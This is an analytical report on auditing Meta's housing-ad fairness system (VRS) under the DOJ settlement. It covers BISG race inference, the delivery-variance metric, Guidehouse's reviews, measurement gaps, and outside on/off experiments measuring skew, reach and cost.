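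The same thing could happen with ads. Suppose one ad in a pair appears only in the rich neighborhood and the other appears equally in both. The disadvantaged group makes up 30% of the first ad's audience and 50% of the second's, a true gap of 20 points. With neighborhood labels, the measured shares are 0% and 50%, a gap of 50 points. Click models can use location and many things related to it, so this is a realistic exception to the rule that errors hide skew.

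Chen and colleagues found in public mortgage data that labeling people by location generally overstated the gap, by an amount that varied strongly with the threshold. They propose using the probabilities directly, so that a person with a 70% chance of belonging to a group counts as 0.7 of a member. This method gives the correct gap of 40 points in the lending example, but it tended to understate gaps in real data. It also requires results for each person, which Meta has but outside auditors don't.

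BISG estimates supported a $98 million fine against a major car-loan company, and critics objected that the method appeared to exaggerate racial gaps. Later, *Imperfect Inferences* (Rieke, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared inferred race with the race Uber users reported. According to Imana and colleagues' summary, the inferences sometimes overstated and sometimes understated disparities but could still be useful for finding their direction. Xin and colleagues linked North Carolina voters to car insurance prices and also found that estimated race could shrink or amplify disparities. They explain that mislabeling mixes the groups together and that the errors also vary with the wealth and racial makeup of neighborhoods.

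Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez found that even the direction of a measured gap can be wrong. They compared seven methods on 267,212 pandemic business loans whose recipients had stated their race, and measured how often each group borrowed from online lenders. A version of BISG that also uses first names overstated the gap between Hispanic and white borrowers by more than 40%, although it was the best method overall at classifying individuals. BISG reversed the gap between Hispanic and Asian borrowers. They don't name a reversal of the gap between Black and white borrowers, the comparison that most ad audits make.

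An auditor therefore can't assume that BISG always errs in the same direction. It would help to run the same pair of ads twice in North Carolina, once with an audience built from stated race and once with an audience built from BISG labels. The ratio between the two gaps would show how much BISG distorts results for that platform, though perhaps not for other states or kinds of ads.

### When the fix learns the proxy

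The settlement's figures for race also come from BISG, with the 50% threshold. Guidehouse, the firm that checks them, acknowledged that the threshold "may have an impact on Variance and Coverage" but considered it reasonable because it is standard practice. Imana and colleagues' results don't apply directly to these figures because the figures compare one ad with its eligible audience instead of with another ad.

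Similar shrinkage is possible. Suppose there are only two groups, and BISG labels 60% of Black users and 10% of white users as Black. If delivery depends only on true race, every measured difference in the Black share is half the true one. An ad whose Black share was really 20 points away from that of its eligible audience would measure 10 points away and just meet a 10% limit.

Meta trained the VRS model to adjust bids in ways that reduce measured skew, and the measurements for race rely on BISG. The model doesn't receive anyone's race or BISG label, but it could still learn to make changes that improve the BISG figures rather than changes that reach more Black users.

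The next example uses invented viewing rates and applies the 47% and 14% error rates to 100 people labeled Black and 100 labeled white. Before the fix, 30% of Black people and 50% of white people see a housing ad. We assume the cheapest way to close the measured gap is to show the ad to more of the white people whom BISG labels Black, perhaps because there is less competition for their attention.

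| Group | People | See the ad before | See the ad after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, labeled Black | 53 | 30% | 30% |
| White, labeled Black | 47 | 50% | 67% |
| Black, labeled white | 14 | 30% | 30% |
| White, labeled white | 86 | 50% | 50% |
| Everyone labeled Black | 100 | 39% | 47% |
| Everyone labeled white | 100 | 47% | 47% |
| Everyone who is Black | 67 | 30% | 30% |
| Everyone who is white | 133 | 50% | 56% |

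The measured gap disappears while the true gap grows from 20 points to 26. This can happen without anyone at the platform intending it. A reviewer who recalculated the result with the same labels would also find no gap.

Some evidence suggests that VRS doesn't behave this way. When Imana and colleagues tested it, they identified race from voter records, which are independent of BISG. In 15 of the 18 comparisons by race, VRS brought the estimated gap between the actual and eligible audiences below 5%. With VRS on, the actual audiences averaged 42% Black users, close to the 43% among matched accounts. If VRS had changed only who carried the right BISG label, these numbers would probably have been further apart. But the test covered six ads in one state, aimed at audiences of only Black and white voters.

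The safest way to check a fix that relies on BISG is to use a measure of race that the fix was not trained on. Voter records can provide one in a few states. Platforms may have a better source. Imana and colleagues note that Meta and LinkedIn have asked users to volunteer demographic information for internal audits. Outsiders can't use those answers, and the people who respond may not be typical. Still, a platform could publish how often BISG mislabels respondents, which would help auditors choose a suitable margin without revealing anyone's race.

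## What the Meta settlement measured and who checked it

In June 2022 Meta agreed to build a system that would reduce skew in housing ads, but the settlement didn't specify by how much. The two sides had until December to negotiate the numbers, or the agreement would expire at the end of the year. On January 9, 2023, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) wrote to the judge that the two sides had agreed on how to measure skew, how much skew an ad could have, and what percentage of ads had to stay within that limit. These terms determined what an outside reviewer could later confirm.

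### How VRS changes who sees an ad

VRS is a feedback loop that runs while an ad does. Timmaraju and colleagues describe these steps:

1. Meta estimates each group's share of the ad's eligible audience. The groups are men and women for gender, and Black, Hispanic, white and other for race, which Meta infers with BISG.
2. As the ad runs, VRS counts its impressions by group, one batch at a time. It adds random noise to each batch so that nobody can work out an individual's group from the totals, a technique called differential privacy.
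3. Before an auction, VRS gives two kinds of information to a machine-learning model called the controller. One is a list of numbers that summarizes what Meta knows about the user, leaving out data that directly describes protected characteristics. The other is whether each group has so far received too many or too few of the ad's impressions.
4. There is one controller for gender and one for race. Each votes either to raise the ad's bid for this user or to leave it alone. A tie leaves the bid alone, so an increase needs both votes.
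5. VRS multiplies the bid by a fixed factor and the auction goes ahead as usual. The resulting impressions enter the next count.

Meta's engineers chose a factor that, in past auctions, would have lifted a housing ad to first place about 40% of the time. They also tested a version that, whenever the controllers don't vote to raise the bid, lowers it enough to send the ad to the bottom of the auction about 85% of the time. The factor is fixed and the controller receives only the direction of an imbalance, so an ad that is 1 point off balance gets the same bid adjustment as one that is 20 points off.

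The controller can favor women without receiving anyone's gender because it learns which patterns of behavior go with gender. The engineers trained it by replaying logged auctions in a simulator and raising bids at random. They scored each batch of impressions by taking the number that went to groups with too few impressions and subtracting the number that went to groups with too many. For example, if women have received too few and men too many, a batch of ten impressions that goes to seven women and three men scores +4. The model assigns a value to each of the ten users, and training adjusts these values until they add up to roughly the batch's score. Over many batches, the kinds of users who tend to appear in high-scoring batches get high values.

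Meta tried both versions on live ads for two weeks. Raising bids alone cut the proportion of ads with more than 10% skew by 54% for gender and 30% for race. Both raising and lowering bids cut it by 76% and 54%. The simulator had predicted larger reductions for the second version, 92% and 68%.

### How the settlement scores an ad

The score starts from two ratios for each group:

eligible ratio = impressions of all ads received by the group's eligible members in the last 30 days / impressions of all ads received by everyone eligible in the last 30 days

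delivery ratio = this ad's impressions shown to the group / all of this ad's impressions

The settlement's measure of skew, delivery variance, is half the sum of the gaps between them, ignoring plus and minus signs:

delivery variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

The letter to the judge calls delivery variance Earth Mover's Distance, and it is not variance in the statistical sense. Suppose the eligible ratio is 50% for men and 50% for women, but 40% of the ad's impressions go to men and 60% to women. The delivery variance is ½ × (10% + 10%), or 10%, which means that moving a tenth of all impressions from women to men would make the ad match its baseline. The ad passes because its variance equals the 10% limit and does not exceed it.

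The baseline gives more weight to people who see more ads. If an ad's eligible audience contains 1,000 men who each saw 200 ads last month and 1,000 women who each saw 300, the eligible ratio is 40% men and 60% women. An ad delivered in those proportions has a delivery variance of zero, while a perfectly even split would score 10%. There's a good reason for this, since Meta can show an ad only to people who are using its platforms. But it also ties the definition of fairness to whatever Meta's system delivered in the past month. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, objects to this and argues that the goal shouldn't depend on earlier delivery. (Her explainer, for the civil rights group Upturn, draws on the work of Imana and colleagues, two of whom gave feedback on it.)

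With four racial groups, a single score can also hide a large loss for a small group. Here is an invented ad:

| | White | Hispanic | Black | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible ratio | 60% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Delivery ratio | 70% | 20% | 0% | 10% |

The delivery variance is ½ × (10% + 0% + 10% + 0%), which is again 10%. The ad is within the limit even though no Black user saw it. VRS would try to correct this by raising the ad's bids for some users, but if it failed, the ad would still count as a success. Scoring each group separately would prevent that.

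### The targets

Coverage is the percentage of housing ads whose delivery variance is at or below a limit:

coverage = housing ads at or below the limit / all housing ads counted

The settlement used limits of 10% and 5%, and Meta had to meet a separate coverage target for each. The targets rose in three stages during 2023 and then stayed the same until the agreement expired in June 2026.

| Ads counted | Characteristic and limit | By April 30, 2023 | By August 31, 2023 | By December 31, 2023, and after |
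|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 impressions | Gender, 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% |
| Over 1,000 impressions | Gender, 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% |
| Over 1,000 impressions | Estimated race, 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% |
| Over 1,000 impressions | Estimated race, 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| At least 300 impressions | Gender, 10% | 80.6% | 84.8% | 90.2% |
| At least 300 impressions | Gender, 5% | 68.5% | 73.4% | 78.3% |
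| At least 300 impressions | Estimated race, 10% | 69.7% | 74.0% | 80.1% |
| At least 300 impressions | Estimated race, 5% | 48.5% | 52.6% | 56.8% |

Even the final targets allow 19% of the larger ads to miss the 10% limit for race, and 39% to miss the 5% limit. Ads with fewer than 300 impressions don't count.

In 2023 the figures also left out some long-running ads, because an ad counted only if it started and ended within the same four-month reporting period. An apartment ad that ran from March to June 2023 fell across two periods, so it appeared in neither. From 2024 an ad counted in the period when it ended, regardless of when it started.

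### Who checked the figures

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer, and the Justice Department consented. Meta also pays the firm, according to Imana and colleagues. Companies usually pay their financial auditors too, so this doesn't discredit the reviews, but it is a reason to look closely at what Guidehouse could check for itself.

Every four months, Meta sent Guidehouse a table with one row for each housing ad that had at least 300 impressions. Each row contained a scrambled ID, the ad's start and end dates, the impression counts by group used to calculate the eligible and delivery ratios, and Meta's calculation of the ad's delivery variance. Guidehouse recalculated the variance of every ad, calculated coverage, and compared it with Meta's figure and the target.

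Guidehouse also tested the calculation process behind those rows. For its review *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (October 2024), it invented 10 million users with surnames, locations and genders, and 10,000 housing ads for them to see. Meta ran this data through its own sampling and race-estimation software 30 times, and Guidehouse did the same calculations independently. The two sets of racial totals differed by at most 0.02%. The test is useful because Guidehouse knew what the data contained, and it goes further than the simple recalculation that Imana and colleagues describe.

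Neither step could show whether the impression counts from real ads were right. Guidehouse had no data on individual users or impressions, and it ran no ads of its own. If Meta's system had recorded some white users' impressions as Black users' impressions, Guidehouse would have received the wrong totals and calculated the same wrong variance as Meta. In every published review, the difference between Meta's coverage and Guidehouse's was 0.0%, which confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the accuracy of the counts.

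### What the reviews found

The first review, Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), came out on June 29, 2023. Guidehouse published four more under the same title, in October 2023, March 2024, June 2024 and October 2024. Meta met all eight targets in all five periods. These are the results for ads with over 1,000 impressions:

| Characteristic and limit | Jan–Apr 2023 | May–Aug 2023 | Sept–Dec 2023 | Jan–Apr 2024 | May–Aug 2024 |
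|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, 10% | 89.7% | 94.5% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 95.1% |
| Gender, 5% | 81.6% | 89.1% | 86.9% | 87.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 82.9% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.7% | 61.6% | 63.4% | 64.3% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse updated the fifth review in December 2024. The U.S. Department of Justice's page on the case, last updated on January 21, 2025, lists no later review. Five more full reporting periods passed before the agreement expired.

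In a July 2023 update to Austin's post, Meta announced that the reviewer had verified that VRS met the agreed standards. This was accurate, but it doesn't show how much difference VRS made, because the targets are levels of coverage rather than improvements, and the letter to the judge gives no figure for coverage before VRS. In the first period, 24.4% of ads with at least 300 impressions were over the 10% limit for race. If VRS had reduced the proportion over the limit by 30% to 54%, as in Meta's live tests, then roughly 35% to 53% of ads would have been over the limit without it. On that estimate, VRS made a substantial difference, but many ads would have been within the limit anyway.

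The margins were sometimes thin. In late 2023, the first period with the final targets, coverage for race at the 10% limit was 81.3% for ads with at least 300 impressions, only 1.2 points above the target. Several weaknesses in the measurement could matter at that scale:

- **Missing users.** Meta estimates an ad's eligible ratio from a sample of up to 6,000 users. While examining results from Guidehouse's test data, Meta found that a software fault was returning samples that were too small. Between November 24 and December 31, 2023, about one sample in ten had less than 75% of the users requested. Guidehouse had no data on sample sizes for the rest of the four-month period, so it extrapolated from those five weeks and concluded that Meta still met the targets. Meta replaced the faulty software in January 2024.
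- **Missing ads.** In early 2024, Guidehouse found that Meta had left some housing ads out of the calculation because their advertisers had also tagged them with another category, such as credit. VRS had still run on them, and Meta met the targets when Guidehouse put them back in.
- **Privacy noise.** In the first review's invented data, noise cut coverage at the 5% limit from 54.2% to 32.9%. In the fifth review's more realistic data it raised coverage slightly, from 53.5% to 54.1%. One invented ad had a variance of 3.1% in one run and 14.1% in another, although nothing about its delivery had changed. Such errors partly cancel out over thousands of ads, but a single ad's score can be unreliable.
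- **The cutoff for estimating race.** Raising the BISG threshold from 50% to 60% shifted coverage by about 2 points in the fifth review's invented data, down at the 5% limit and up at the 10% limit.

In the fifth review, Guidehouse assumed that every ad with an undersized sample or inconsistent impression counts was over the limit, then recalculated coverage. For ads with at least 300 impressions, coverage for race at the 10% limit fell from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the target of 80.1%. This worst-case calculation is more convincing than an argument that the data problems probably don't matter.

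Guidehouse's standard for sample size was too lenient, though. It treated about 385 users as enough because a sample that size estimates a percentage to within 5 points, with 95% confidence. That error is as large as the stricter limit the sample is supposed to help check. At the usual size of 4,500 to 6,000 users, the same formula gives an error of 1.3 to 1.5 points. Very small samples were rare by 2024, so the lenient standard probably had little effect on the totals.

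### The case for the settlement

Despite these weaknesses, the settlement was much easier to check than a general promise to be fair, because it set numerical targets before the results came in and anyone could compare the two. Meta voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit ads but published no targets for them, so outsiders have no standard for judging those results.

Meta also had to provide any information necessary to verify its compliance, and according to the Justice Department, the judge had the final say in disputes about what that included. Next TV's *Meta's Targeted Ad System Now Under Court Oversight* quotes the department as calling this the first court oversight of Meta's system for targeting and delivering ads. The settlement also covered housing ads that Meta fails to recognize as housing ads, which were an obvious loophole. Every four months, Meta had to check a sample and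 report how many it had misclassified.

The scoring method also has strengths. Each ad is scored separately and the direction of the gap is ignored, so opposite skews can't cancel out. Meta is responsible for skew whatever the cause, so the government doesn't have to prove what went wrong inside the optimizer. Regular reviews did uncover faults, although Meta itself found the sampling problem.

This design mainly lacked a way to tighten the targets as Meta improved. By mid-2024, coverage for race at the 10% limit was 85.5% for the larger ads. Meta could have let that fall by 4.5 percentage points without violating the agreement.

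### Counting impressions instead of people

Imana and colleagues identify three ways Meta could have met the targets under the settlement's terms without giving more people access to housing ads. Their examples do not establish whether Meta used any of them.

The first is the earlier case of an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. If the eligible ratio is 50% for each gender, the ad's delivery variance is zero. The same formula applied to people instead of impressions gives 49%.

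A real ad is unlikely to look like this, but milder versions are plausible. The training method that Timmaraju and colleagues describe gives the same credit for showing an ad to someone from an underserved group whether it is that person's first view or their tenth. Some users' groups are probably easier to predict from their behavior, so the controller might keep raising bids for the same people. Other parts of Meta's system may limit repetition, but the settlement's score doesn't measure it.

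Reach is closer to the harm the lawsuit was about than repeated views are, because a person who never sees an ad can't respond to it. Repeated views still matter, since someone may ignore an ad the first time and respond to it the third.

### Leaving out the largest ads

Coverage gives every ad the same weight, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million, although the larger ad affects about a thousand times as many people. Meta could therefore meet its targets with small ads while the largest ones missed the limit.

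To estimate how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues used political ads, because Meta publishes data on their spending and impressions. They sampled about 33,000 ads that ran in the US in 2024 and had at least 300 impressions each. Together the ads had 1.3 billion impressions, most of which came from a few very large campaigns.

| Ads allowed to miss the limit | Impressions affected if Meta chose them at random | Impressions affected if Meta chose the largest |
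|---|---|---|
| 19% (race, 10% limit) | 19% | 78.9% |
| 39% (race, 5% limit) | 39% | 90.3% |

In the worst case, 81% coverage would apply to only about a fifth of all impressions. This estimate assumes that housing ads vary in size as much as political ads do. Imana and colleagues consider the assumption consistent with other data from Meta, but election campaigns may well run more very large ads than landlords do.

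The researchers describe this as Meta applying VRS only to small advertisers, which slightly overstates it. The Justice Department announced that VRS would operate on all housing ads, and switching it off for large campaigns would have contradicted that announcement. But VRS could run on every ad and work less well for the largest campaigns, and the coverage figure would not show the difference.

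In the published results of all five reviews, coverage was higher for ads with over 1,000 impressions than for the full set of ads with at least 300. This is weak evidence that Meta wasn't meeting its targets by favoring the smallest ads. Small ads show more random variation, which could explain the pattern by itself, and the figures don't distinguish an ad with 2,000 impressions from one with 2 million.

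### Reaching equality by showing fewer ads

Delivery variance depends only on each group's share of an ad's impressions. Suppose an ad with an eligible ratio of 50% for each gender would make 600 impressions on men and 400 on women without VRS. All three of these alternatives reduce its variance from 10% to zero:

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without VRS | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Raise women to the men's level | 600 | 600 | 1,200 |
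| Move impressions from men to women | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Cut men to the women's level | 400 | 400 | 800 |

The last row shows an example of leveling down. Women gain nothing and men lose a third of their impressions, but the result counts as perfect under the settlement.

Lowering bids for an overserved group doesn't have to lead to this, because the money saved can be spent on other users. But if those users cost more to reach, the same budget buys fewer impressions. Imana and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which fairness rules for ad delivery risked leveling down unless they also kept total impressions from falling. The settlement had no such requirement, and Guidehouse received no cost data, which might have revealed the problem.

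### Repairs for each gap

Imana and colleagues propose a change for each of these problems, and Ebadolahi's explainer turns the same ideas into minimum standards for future cases.

| Gap | Proposed repair | Data the reviewer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated impressions count as much as new viewers | Calculate variance from the number of people reached in each group | Reach by group, which Guidehouse didn't receive |
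| Small and large ads count equally | Set coverage targets for separate tiers of audience size and spending, and check whether the ads that miss the limit are the large ones | Impressions per ad, which Guidehouse had, and spending, which it didn't |
| Equality can come from cutting impressions | Address leveling down explicitly, for example by not letting total impressions fall | Results for comparable ads without VRS |

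The second repair would be the easiest to start. Guidehouse already had impression counts for each ad, so with no new access and very little work it could have reported what percentage of all impressions came from ads within the limit. If the 85.5% of ads within the limit accounted for about the same share of impressions, the worry about large campaigns would mostly disappear. If they accounted for only 40%, most impressions would have come from ads outside the limit, which the headline figure doesn't show.

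Meta's table would need one more column for each group to count the people reached. The impression figures would still be worth keeping, because an ad could reach equal numbers of men and women but be shown to the men five times as often.

Preventing leveling down is harder because someone has to pay for the impressions the fix would otherwise remove. If advertisers pay, landlords with fixed budgets will reach fewer people. Ebadolahi argues that any extra cost to advertisers should be visible to them and as small as possible, which implies that Meta should absorb most of it. A reviewer would also need to know how many impressions each group would have received without VRS. The table Meta sent to Guidehouse can't show this, because VRS had already influenced every ad in it. Meta could estimate those numbers by leaving VRS off for a small random sample of ads, as it did in its own live tests,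 but those ads would run with the skew the settlement was meant to reduce.

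## Running the same ad with and without the fix

To measure how much VRS changed ad delivery, an auditor has to compare delivery with and without it. The auditor can measure ads before and after the launch, or run two copies of an ad at the same time, one with the fix and one without. The second design usually gives stronger evidence, but it requires that the auditor be able to turn the fix on or off.

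### Comparing before with after

The Google campaign for small-business support shows what can go wrong with a before-and-after comparison. Corpus and Koenecke had 31 weeks of data from April to November 2024, when the campaign targeted everyone in the state. As a remedy, they then gave different gender groups separate budgets for six weeks in January and February 2025. Among users whom Google labeled male or female, men's share of impressions fell from 55.0% to 52.2% in ads that aimed for clicks and targeted one gender at a time. The remedy may have caused the drop, but the ads offered information about taxes and business grants, and perhaps more women look for that in January than in summer.

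When the ads also targeted users of unknown gender, men's share was 54.7% (99% confidence interval: 53.3% to 56.1%). The interval includes the original 55.0%, so there may have been no change.

Other platform updates cause similar confusion. In January 2023 Austin announced both the launch of VRS and the end of Special Ad Audiences, so a comparison of housing ads from 2022 and 2023 would combine the effects of both changes.

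An auditor can remove some of this background change by using a comparison group, such as the college ads suggested earlier. This method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose the skew in housing ads falls from 12 points to 5, while the skew in college ads falls from 10 to 8. The auditor can attribute 5 of the 7 points to the fix, provided that both kinds of ads would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That assumption is hard to check when the platform updates different kinds of ads separately.

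### A switch that advertisers can reach

If two copies of an ad run at the same time, the season and most platform updates affect both. Imana and colleagues realized that any advertiser can run one copy with VRS and one without. Advertisers have to tell Meta whether a campaign is for housing, jobs or certain other categories. The researchers inferred from public statements by Meta and the Justice Department that declaring an ad as housing turns VRS on automatically.

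The researchers used ads for things other than housing, which can run undeclared, and declared one copy of each as housing. They avoided real housing ads because Meta requires the declaration for those and might reject an undeclared one, along with the advertiser's future ads. To their knowledge, Meta doesn't reject other ads for being declared as housing. They also argued that the false declaration wouldn't harm users, since it only subjects the ad to stricter fairness rules.

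Meta controls the switch and could restrict it at any time. Meta's developer guide *Special Ad Categories*, updated in May 2026, warns that the company may pause ads with an incorrect category until the advertiser corrects it. Since January 2025, US advertisers have also had to declare ads for financial products and services, so an auditor can no longer use those ads as the undeclared copy.

### The 36 pairs

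Imana and colleagues ran ads for golf, a hair product, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They tested each ad three times for race and three times for gender, which made 36 pairs. The two copies in a pair went to separate lists of 30,000 North Carolina voters, each split equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the tests for race, the viewers' region indicated their race. Each copy ran for 24 hours with a budget of $20 and the goal of sending people to a website. Each got at least 1,100 impressions, and the average was about 1,500. The whole experiment cost about $1,440.

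VRS brought delivery variance by race from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 pairs, and to below 5% in 15. Variance by gender was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs without VRS, and VRS lowered it further in only some of them.

With 1,500 impressions, chance typically moves a group's measured share by about 1.3 percentage points. The results for race are too large and consistent to be due to chance.

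VRS began to take effect a few hours into each run. The earlier impressions still count, so VRS has to overshoot the target to make up for them. If the first 300 of 1,500 impressions go to an audience that is 62% Black and the target is 43%, the other 1,200 have to average about 38%. In Meta's own test, which compared live housing ads with a control group, Timmaraju and colleagues found that the improvement rose sharply in the first few days and took about two weeks to level off. One-day runs may therefore understate VRS's effect on longer campaigns.

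### Declaring the ad as a job or credit ad

Imana and colleagues tested whether VRS works equally well for job and credit ads, which have no published targets. They ran more copies of the hair-product ad on three audiences, declaring some as job ads and others as credit ads. The last column below compares each result with 42%, their estimate of the Black share of the eligible audience.

| How the advertiser declared the ad | Black share of impressions | Distance from 42% |
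|---|---|---|
| Not declared (no VRS) | 60–65% | 18–23 points |
| Job or credit | 55–60% | 13–18 points |
| Housing | 43–44% | 1–2 points |

The job and credit copies were much closer to the ads without VRS than to the housing copies. The smallest difference between a housing copy and a job or credit copy was about 11 percentage points. This is roughly six standard errors for two ads with 1,500 impressions each, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

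Imana and colleagues take this as evidence that Meta applies more lenient standards to job and credit ads. That's plausible, but the bid adjustment might also be too weak for those ads. Meta's engineers originally set its size using past auctions for housing ads, and a multiplier that often wins those auctions may win fewer when Meta treats the ad as a job ad.

The larger weakness is that this result comes from one ad and three audiences. Even the housing settlement allows 19% of the larger ads to miss the 10% limit for race, so one ad can't show what proportion of job ads miss it. An ad for a hair product is also an odd substitute for a job ad. Running all six ads on three audiences, with each of the four possible declarations, would take 72 ads and cost another $1,440.

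### What else the declaration changes

Declaring an ad as housing turns on VRS and also applies the limits on targeting by age, gender and location that date from the 2019 settlement. According to Meta, the advertiser also can't set bid multipliers, which adjust bids for chosen kinds of users. Imana and colleagues gave both copies of the ad the same targeting, so these limits shouldn't explain the difference in who saw each copy.

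Changes that the advertiser can't see are a more serious concern. Meta agreed to remove some inputs from its models for housing, job and credit ads. The housing copy may therefore have run with a different click model as well as with VRS, and the experiment can't directly separate their effects.

The job and credit copies are a useful check here, although the researchers ran them for another purpose. Meta applies the same targeting limits to job and credit ads and promised to remove inputs for them too. If these changes had lowered the Black share to 43% or 44%, they should have lowered it as far for the job and credit copies. They didn't, so the main cause must be something that works differently for housing ads, and VRS is the obvious candidate. This reasoning also depends on one ad.

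### Is the baseline circular?

The settlement uses an ad's eligible ratio as the baseline, but outsiders can't see the data behind it. Imana and colleagues instead used the average results of all their ads with VRS on, which were 42% Black and 58% white, and 45% men and 55% women. They reasoned that if VRS works as intended, its errors should cancel out over many ads.

This is partly circular, because it assumes that VRS's target is correct. Suppose VRS wrongly pushed every ad towards an audience that was 30% Black. The average would be 30%, every ad with VRS would score close to zero, and an ad without VRS that matched its eligible audience perfectly would look badly skewed. On its own, this method can show that VRS gives different ads similar audiences, but not that those audiences are correct.

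The researchers also had evidence that doesn't depend on delivery. They uploaded the lists for each group separately and asked Meta how many accounts it had matched. Meta gives only a range, so they used the midpoint. The matched accounts were 43% Black and 57% white, and 45% men and 55% women. These figures are within one percentage point of the averages from the ads, which makes the wrong-target explanation much less likely.

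But the match rates count people, whereas the eligible ratio gives more weight to people who see more ads. If the Black users in these audiences saw 20% more ads each than the white users did, the eligible ratio for Black users would be about 47.5% instead of 43%. An ad with a 42% Black audience would then be 5.5 points off. It would still be within the 10% limit, but not the 5% one, and some of the scores without VRS would change too. The finding that VRS brought all 18 ads below 10% is therefore more secure than the finding that it brought 15 of them below 5%. (Meta would also score these ads differently because it estimates race with BISG.)

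### Different audiences and no real housing ads

Because the two copies in a pair had separate lists, other advertisers might have competed harder for one list than the other. But Imana and colleagues drew the lists at random, so such differences should add noise without consistently favoring VRS. It is hard to explain 18 results in the same direction as noise.

To save money, they didn't repeat the tests for race with the regions swapped. If people in the regions that supplied the Black users happened to be online more that day, an ad without VRS would look racially skewed even though the difference was regional. VRS would narrow that gap too, because region and race coincide in these tests. So the missing swap casts more doubt on how racially skewed the ads were at the start than on whether VRS reduced the imbalance.

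The hardest limitation to address is that none of the six ads was for housing. A golf ad with a housing label may attract different clicks and compete with different ads than an apartment ad would. Meta also uses reviewers and machine learning to identify an ad's category, so it could in principle recognize a mislabeled ad and treat it differently, though nothing suggests that it did. Meta's two-week trial makes this less of a concern because it used real housing ads and also found a large reduction in skew. That trial, by Timmaraju and colleagues, measured race with BISG and didn't report reach or cost, but the outside experiment by Imana and colleagues used stated race and reported both.

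### Fewer people for the same money

Across the 36 pairs, turning VRS on reduced the number of people an ad reached by 9.82% on average and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%. These are largely the same finding, since reaching 9.82% fewer people with a fixed budget raises the cost per person by about 10.9%. The copies without VRS still ran in a market where VRS was changing the bids of real housing ads, so the comparison shows what VRS costs one advertiser but not how it affects prices across the platform.

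A loss of this size can cancel the benefit to the group that VRS is supposed to help. The table below shows a new calculation for an ad that reaches 1,000 people without VRS and 902 with it. It assumes that VRS brings each group exactly to its estimated eligible share, and that people are split between groups in the same proportions as impressions.

| Underserved group | Share without VRS | Share with VRS | People reached without VRS | People reached with VRS |
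|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black users | 30% | 43% | 300 | 388 |
| Black users | 39% | 43% | 390 | 388 |
| Women | 50% | 55% | 500 | 496 |

When the original skew is large, the underserved group clearly gains. When it is 4 or 5 points, the group gets a larger share of a smaller audience, so the ad reaches about as many of its members as before and fewer people outside it. Most of the gender comparisons started with less than 5 points of skew, so VRS may have done little for the underserved gender in those ads. The loss of reach varied from pair to pair, so this is the trade-off for a typical ad and not the result for any particular one.

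Both groups can also lose exposure, as they did in four of the six hair-product pairs. In a fifth pair, one group lost a lot of exposure and the other did not gain a corresponding amount.

### Splitting the budget instead

Imana and colleagues next asked whether a fix has to cost this much reach. They divided a $20 budget into four campaigns of $5 each, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They then compared the combined results with those of a single $20 ad with VRS on. They did this 36 times, using the same six ads. In the vast majority of comparisons, splitting the budget reached more Black users, more white users, more men and more women, and it cost less per person. (They plotted the individual results but didn't report an average difference.)

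This is good evidence that VRS reached fewer people than the same money could have, possibly because VRS bids more to win auctions it would otherwise lose, while a separate campaign can look for the cheapest ways to reach people in its group. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

Ebadolahi concludes that VRS "unnecessarily increases cost to advertisers". The comparison only partly supports this, because the two methods had different targets. Equal budgets are meant to produce an even split, whereas the settlement's baseline for these audiences was about 42% Black. A campaign that reached exactly 50% Black users would have a delivery variance of about 8%, worse than most of the ads with VRS. Imana and colleagues report reach and cost for budget splitting, but not skew. Dividing the budget in proportion to the eligible ratio would make the comparison fairer.

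Equal spending doesn't guarantee equal impressions either, as Corpus and Koenecke acknowledge. In their Google campaign, men accounted for 49.9% of spending on the ads that targeted one gender at a time and aimed for clicks, but they got 52.2% of the impressions because women cost more to reach. Budgets may need regular adjustment as prices change.

Splitting a budget between groups also doesn't control how the optimizer distributes spending within each group. *Advertising for Demographically Fair Outcomes* (2020) examined how Facebook divided an advertiser's budget within lists of voters. Depending on their age and gender, groups received between about 0.4 and 1.6 times their proportional share of the spending. Splitting a budget by race and gender could therefore leave a large skew by age.

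In practice, the methods differ most in what they need to know about people. The split campaigns used voters' self-reported race. The VRS controller has to work without knowing anyone's race. Most landlords don't know the race of the people they want to reach, and Meta's rules don't let them target housing ads by gender. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split budgets for advertisers, using the kind of inference it already uses for VRS. But Meta would then have to sort individual users into racial groups to decide which campaign could reach them, whereas VRS uses BISG only to produce noisy totals. Some of the reach lost under VRS may result from this privacy protection, and splitting would lose some of its advantage when BISG put people in the wrong group.

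The experiment compared budget splitting with VRS but not with an ordinary ad. Corpus and Koenecke made that comparison on Google, though across different seasons, and found that targeting one gender at a time substantially raised the cost per impression. The increase was smaller when the campaigns also included people of unknown gender. A better remedy than VRS may still cost the platform or its advertisers money.

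### Replies and repeats

Meta doesn't appear to have responded publicly to these findings, and no other group seems to have published a repeat of the on/off test.

Imana, Shen and colleagues provide the data behind each set of experiments, including the job, credit and budget-splitting runs, in *Research Outputs from External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts*. Other researchers could use it to rescore the ads against the match rates or calculate the skew of the split campaigns without buying more ads. The team has already corrected the original version of the paper, which miscalculated how VRS affected the reach and cost of the hair-product ad among men, and they report that the correction didn't change their conclusions.

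## What outsiders cannot see and what access would help

Imana and colleagues could measure the effect of VRS on an ad's audience by running the same ad with and without it. They couldn't see how VRS produced that effect, because Meta doesn't disclose the numbers it uses to decide each auction. Outsiders who had those numbers could settle some of the remaining doubts about the repair, but settling others would require a different kind of access.

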